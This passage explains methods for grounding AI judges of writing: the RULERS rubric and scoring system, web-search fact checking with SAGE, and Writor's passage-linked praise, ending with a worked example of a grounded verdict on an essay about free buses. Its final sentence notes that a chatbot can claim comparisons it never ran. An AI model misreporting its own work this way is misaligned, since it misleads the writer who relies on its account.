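### RULERS: a fixed rubric, quotations and human scores

Hong and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a system called RULERS. A model first converts the rubric into a fixed specification. For the American school essays, this contains four qualities (claim, evidence, organisation and language), 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score levels, and a rule for the kind of evidence each item needs. RULERS stores this with a code that would change if anyone altered the specification, and uses the same version for every essay. This stops the judge from reinterpreting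 the rubric each time, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it also preserves any vagueness in the original.

Software then splits the essay into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The judge rates every checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and supplies quotations with their sentence numbers. A program checks that the quoted words appear where the judge says they do. If a quality has n items with ratings d₁ to dₙ, and its scale runs from L to U, its score is:

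quality score = L + (U − L) × (d₁ + … + dₙ) / 2n, rounded to a whole number

Five items rated 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 add up to 6 out of a possible 10. On a scale from 1 to 6, the score is 1 + 5 × 0.6, or 4.

To align these results with human scores, RULERS fits a formula to 200 human-scored texts. The formula's inputs include the quality scores, the judge's stated confidence and the essay's length. RULERS then applies a form of quantile matching so that the final scores are spread out like the human ones.

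Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on 7,421 American school essays, 1,979 essays by learners of English, 1,038 summaries and 611 short texts written from structured data. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models. They compared RULERS with a single overall score, a separate score for each quality, the CheckEval checklist, and AutoScore, which extracts the relevant parts of a text before scoring it. RULERS had the highest QWK in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and collection. CheckEval had a higher QWK than RULERS on summaries with both Llama models.

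The alternatives had not used any human scores, which gave RULERS an advantage. Hong and colleagues therefore also calibrated them on the same 200 texts. They then removed parts of RULERS one at a time. These are the QWK figures with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Texts | Overall score | Overall score, calibrated | Full RULERS | Without fixed specification | Without quoted evidence | Without matching to human distribution |
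|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 | 0.677 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| Learners' essays | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 | 0.506 | 0.509 | 0.491 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.340 |
| Texts from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 | 0.548 | 0.561 | 0.504 |

On the school essays, calibration accounts for about a third of the difference between a plain overall score and RULERS. Removing the quotations lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05. These drops are about the size of the standard errors, so the drop on any one collection could be chance, but agreement fell on all four. Removing the final matching lowered agreement more. That version still used the formula fitted to human scores, so its figures don't show how RULERS would do without any calibration.

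Each of these losses is much smaller than the 0.167 gap between the calibrated overall score and RULERS on the school essays. Length could account for some of the rest of the gap. RULERS's formula included length, while the calibrated alternatives used only their own scores, and none of the reduced versions left length out. When Rangel and Davalos scored similar school essays by length alone, they reached 0.688, close to the 0.708 for RULERS. A fairer test would add length to the calibrated overall score too.

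### Qualities that no single passage shows

A judge can support "states a clear position" by quoting one sentence. Evidence of coherence takes at least a paragraph, and tone and overall flow are qualities of the whole text. Hong and colleagues generated the specification for the school essays three times, and on average 7 of the 20 items concerned the whole text. For these items, the judge writes a short diagnosis and adds a few supporting quotations. If no passage could justify a rating, RULERS records more uncertainty or refers the essay to a person. Hong and colleagues leave better ways of grounding judgements of such qualities to future research.

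Their worked example shows the difficulty. A pupil wrote an essay urging people to join the Seagoing Cowboys, who crossed the ocean to help others after the Second World War. The judge called the essay's progression formulaic and quoted "for a few different reasons" and "In conclusion, I strongly encourage you to join". Both are stock phrases, and both appear in the essay. But an essay with a surprising and well-ordered argument could contain them too, so checking whether the progression is formulaic would mean reading the whole essay.

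### Accurate quotations and wrong judgements

A program can check that quoted words appear in an essay, but this proves only that the model did not invent them. Suppose the model gives the essay on free buses full marks for dealing with cost, and quotes "The savings on ticket machines would cover much of the expense." Even if the quotation is accurate, its claim could be false, the next page could contradict it, or the essay could say nothing else about cost. Quotations are even less useful for showing that something is missing, because no passage can prove that the essay never says who would pay.

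The order of the reply also matters. Hong and colleagues' printed prompt has the model give its checklist ratings before its quotations, so the quotations can't have produced the ratings unless the model reasons beforehand. Locking the evidence before rating avoids this problem, although the model could still misinterpret the passages it has chosen.

A writer can also damage an essay on purpose to test whether a quoted passage affected its score, by replacing the passage with neutral text of about the same length. Replacing a different passage in the original essay helps check whether any change would lower the score. If the score stays the same without the quoted passage, the passage may not have affected it, or another passage may support the same score.

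It also helps to start a new conversation and ask for a score based only on the quotations and the criterion. If the new score is very different, something else in the essay probably influenced the original one. The writer can then ask for the best quotations to support a low score. If they are as convincing as those for the high score, the quotations alone don't show which score is right.

Comparing RULERS with a version that omits quotations shows how much asking for evidence improved agreement on average, but not whether a particular quotation determined a particular score.

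### Checking claims against the web

The model needs an outside source to check an essay's facts, because quotations from the essay can't show whether they are right. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) describes an early system that checks short factual answers by searching the web. The judge model writes a search query, summarises up to three results, and notes whether they support or contradict the answer. It uses these notes to write a better query. After a fixed number of rounds, it calls the answer right or wrong and gives a reason.

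Badshah and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the majority view of three human annotators on two sets of questions. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers without searching, its agreement with that majority (Cohen's kappa) was 0.38 on both sets. With searches, it rose to 0.70 on one set and 0.91 on the other. Without searches, the judges accepted too many wrong answers, such as the wrong singer for a television theme song. A search found the right one.

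Searching also causes errors. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the system disagreed with the annotators. In 23, it had misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing, and in 15 it had found incomplete evidence. The models are old, and current chatbots that can search may do better, but they can still misread a claim.

For an essay, the model would first have to list the claims that a source could confirm or contradict. In the essay on free buses, these include the budget figure, the date another city abolished fares, and the words attributed to the mayor. The writer should get a link for each claim and open it, because a model's summary of a source can be wrong too.

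Claims to novelty are harder to check. Badshah and colleagues did not test them, but a similar search could look for earlier versions of an argument. "Nobody has proposed free buses" is easy to disprove with one article, but checking "This is the first essay to argue that free buses would be faster because nobody would queue to pay" requires a search for that argument in different words. One earlier example would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, because the queries might miss the argument or it might appear in a book or local newspaper that the search engine doesn't cover. It is more informative to ask for the closest earlier text and how the new essay differs from it.

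Searches can also confirm a magazine's word limit or show that it published an essay on the same subject last month. They can't settle whether the argument follows from its facts, the prose is graceful or anyone will want to finish the essay. An essay can be dull even if every sentence is true, and a wrong figure in an excellent draft may take only a minute to correct.

### Praise for something in particular

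Praise, like criticism, can be grounded in the text. Writor, the writing-centre tool described in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, links each piece of praise to a highlighted passage in the draft. When a writer opens a draft, Writor first shows at most five criticisms and three pieces of praise, and it is designed not to supply sentences the writer could copy. It runs on GPT-4.1-mini, and its designers drew partly on interviews with ten writing tutors.

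Two of the researchers audited 36 pieces of praise from four texts and judged that all 36 suited the sentence in question and 33 mentioned specific details. Writor's praise was 20.2% more specific, measured by the number of noun phrases, than praise from a single prompt for both praise and criticism. It also scored 51.9% higher for positive sentiment, so more specific praise can also be warmer.

The audit was small, and the tool's developers ran it. It also tested only whether the praise suited a sentence, not whether the draft was good. Writor looks for strengths in every draft, so its praise is weak evidence of the quality of the whole. A writer can still use the passage it picks and the reason it gives to decide whether the strength is real and try to repeat it elsewhere.

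Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers later reviewed the tool. On a five-point scale, they rated the balance of praise and criticism 3.84 on average, and the overall helpfulness of the feedback 3.00. They rated specificity lowest of the six aspects of feedback quality. In interviews, two people found some comments too general and three found some too specific. One worried that such specific comments would pressure writers to make the suggested changes.

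### One verdict, rewritten

Suppose a chatbot tells the writer of the essay on free buses, "This is an exceptionally strong essay with an original, compelling argument, and it is ready for publication." If the model also had last year's winning entry, the city's budget and a search engine, a grounded version might look like the following example, whose details are invented.

| Part of the verdict | What the model reports |
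|---|---|
| Observed | The first paragraph states the main claim, and the next three each give a reason for it. The essay puts the annual cost at $4 million, but the city's budget says $6 million. No sentence explains who would pay. |
| Inferred | The story of the nurse who walks home from her night shift will probably move readers, because it shows what a fare costs one person. Sceptical readers will probably lose confidence when they reach the section on cost. |
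| Compared | In both orders, the model preferred last year's winner, mainly because it answers its strongest objection. The model preferred this essay's opening. A search found an earlier article with the same argument about boarding times. |
| Not assessed | The model has not seen this year's other entries and has no record of how well it predicts the jury's choices. It found no source for the passenger figures. |

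The writer can check the observations by reading her essay and the budget. The inferences are still the model's opinion until she tries the essay on a few sceptical readers. Labelling them as inferences doesn't make them more accurate. She should also check that the comparisons took place, because a chatbot can write that it preferred last year's winner "in both orders" after reading the two essays only once, or without having the winning essay at all.
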